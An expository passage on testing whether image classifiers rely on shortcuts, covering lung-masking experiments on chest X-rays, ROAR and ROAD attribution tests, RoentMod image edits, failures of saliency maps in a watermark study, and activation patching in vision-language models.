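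It is hard to remove all the information about a body part from a medical image. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and blacked out the lungs, either along their outline or with a rectangle. Networks trained and tested on the same kind of image had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 for fluid around the lungs, even when the rectangle hid a large part of the image. A simple model that received only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72.

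For all five conditions, the networks trained on intact X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images that showed only the lungs, which seemed even more suspicious. But one of the conditions is an enlarged heart, and the heart remains visible when the lungs are cut out along their outline. Fluid beside the lungs may remain visible too. The images that showed only the lungs were also less like the images used in training. A network's internal representation of them had an average similarity of 0.76 to that of the full image, compared with 0.90 for images without lungs.

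Sourget and colleagues therefore enlarged the black area step by step. For most conditions, the AUC dropped most only when most of the image was gone, and for pneumonia it stayed above chance until the whole image was black. They also asked a radiology resident to read some of the images. In those without lungs, the resident found only 2 of 35 cases, one of them an enlarged heart. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the networks used something a doctor wouldn't recognise as evidence.

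Testing at another hospital revealed the shortcut in the pneumonia network, but the results of that kind of test are harder to interpret here. The networks trained on X-rays without lungs did poorly, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63. Unfamiliar input may have contributed, because the test used intact X-rays, which these networks had never trained on. Even the networks trained on intact X-rays reached AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.72.

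### Controls that add a cue

A mask can itself reveal the answer, as the object-shaped holes in POPE's photographs could, and a retrained network can learn to recognise such holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this problem strongly affects ROAR and similar tests. The shape of the removed area revealed information about the category, so the retrained network's score didn't show how much evidence the removed pixels contained.

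ROAD fills the holes left by removed pixels with values calculated from the surrounding pixels plus a little noise, which makes the holes hard for the network to detect. It also needs no retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. But according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), ROAD still favours attribution methods that produce blurry maps, as ROAR does.

In a subtler case, Sourget and colleagues found that networks trained to detect glaucoma from photographs of the eye were sensitive to the size of the cut-out around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the disc, and networks trained on images that showed only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for those trained without it. When the researchers enlarged the cut-outs even slightly for one class of image and not the other, the disc-only networks reached an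 AUC of 1.0. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so a higher score on disc-only images may not mean that the networks use signs of the disease.

The same problem applies to the brain scans, since the outline of the blacked-out brain may help a network classify the background. An experimenter can check for this by training a network on the masks alone, as black-and-white shapes. If that network scores above chance, the masks carry a cue about the class. Masks of a fixed size and shape remove that cue, but they usually hide too much of some images and too little of others.

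With fixed weights, the network may react to the black rectangle itself, much as it may react to the seams in a shuffled picture. Lotfinia and colleagues used matched masks to check for this, but they could use the mirror-image position for only 322 of their 452 X-rays. In 119, they had to shift the rectangle because it would have overlapped the marked region, and in 11, the region was so large that they had to put the rectangle in a corner.

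Adding evidence to an image leaves no holes in it. *RoentMod* (2025) uses an image generator to add a realistic finding, such as a lung mass, to a healthy chest X-ray. In every diagnostic model that its developers tested, adding one finding changed the predicted probabilities of all the others. They interpret this as a sign that the models rely on shortcuts, since a mass isn't evidence of a hernia. But some findings occur together, and a generator trained on real X-rays may add signs of a second disease along with the first. A radiologist would have to check the altered images for such signs before anyone attributed the changes to shortcuts in the diagnostic model.

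### Attribution maps

For all these controls, the experimenter must decide in advance what to remove. An attribution map seems to avoid this because it highlights the pixels that mattered for an answer, so it might reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of. Sourget and colleagues used one to find that a network used pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart. But in the glaucoma images, the map highlighted the optic disc without showing whether the network used the disc's structure or only its size.

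A saliency map may also have little to do with the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking this by randomising a trained network's weights, or the labels it learns from, and seeing whether the map changes. A map that stays much the same can't be explaining what the network learned, and some widely used methods produced such maps.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps can detect a known shortcut. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not predict the animal. The third had no watermarks.

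Networks trained on the first version had an AUC of 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, showing that they had used the watermark as a shortcut. Networks trained on the second version had an AUC of 0.89 on both.

The maps didn't reveal whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training or an uninformative one. With all five attribution methods, the watermark's area received about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was present, whichever version the network had trained on. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while its usefulness in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received even more importance in networks trained without any watermarks, and an edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network produced similar maps.

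Some networks may need to process an uninformative watermark, called a suppressor, in order to see the animal beneath it, but this can't explain the results for the networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The pictures were otherwise the same and the networks performed equally well, but three of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how much a feature stands out in the picture. A map can still suggest which feature to test, and researchers can then use a control input to check whether the network relies on it.

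Impossible combinations of features are also a problem for some attribution methods. SHAP, which Sourget and colleagues used, replaces parts of the input many times and averages the effects. When Borgonovo and colleagues applied it to the Boston regression, it gave the tax rate an importance of 448 for a house that the model had valued at 6.0. SHAP had calculated this from predictions for combinations of features that no house has, including one prediction of −1000.

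### Following the evidence through the layers

Scores and maps can't show what happened inside a network when its answer stayed the same. Vankadaru and DuTell studied vision-language models that receive an unexpected picture, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Across 11 open models, the answer matched the picture 64% to 82% of the time and was otherwise the expected one. A model that says "parrot" for both the eagle and a real parrot may have processed the eagle and still given the expected answer, even though swapping the two pictures would suggest that it ignores them.

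The researchers therefore measured the margin, which is how strongly a model favors the answer shown in the picture over the expected one. The margin can change even when the model's answer doesn't. Blurring only the unexpected object lowered the margin in most models, while greying an equal area elsewhere barely changed it. Cutting the object out and pasting it back at its original size didn't change the margin, so the editing itself did not cause the drop.

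They then traced the evidence from the picture through the layers, using a technique called activation patching:

1. Give the model an altered picture, such as a greyscale copy, and save its internal activity.
2. Give it the original picture, but overwrite the activity in one group of layers with the saved activity, either at the positions that hold the picture or at the position where the answer will appear.
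3. Measure how much of the fall in the margin this reproduces.

In early layers, overwriting the picture positions reproduced the whole effect, and in late layers, most or all of it came from the answer position. The picture enters at one place and the answer leaves at another, so information has to move between them at some point. It did so between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers. The route was much the same when the picture agreed with the model's expectation. In most of the models, disabling 20 components that write the evidence into the answer reversed between 4% and 25% of the answers that had followed the picture, more than disabling random components did.

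Activation patching gives direct evidence that a model uses what it reads from the picture, whereas a probe shows only that the information is present inside the model. But patching needs access to the model's internals, and it mixes activity from two pictures, which may produce a combination unlike what the later layers received in training. The result also depends on which altered picture is used. When Vankadaru and DuTell took the saved activity from a different picture of the same scene, one that matched the model's expectation, the crossing point shifted. The share of the effect that passed through the words of the question ranged from almost none in one model to more than half in another.
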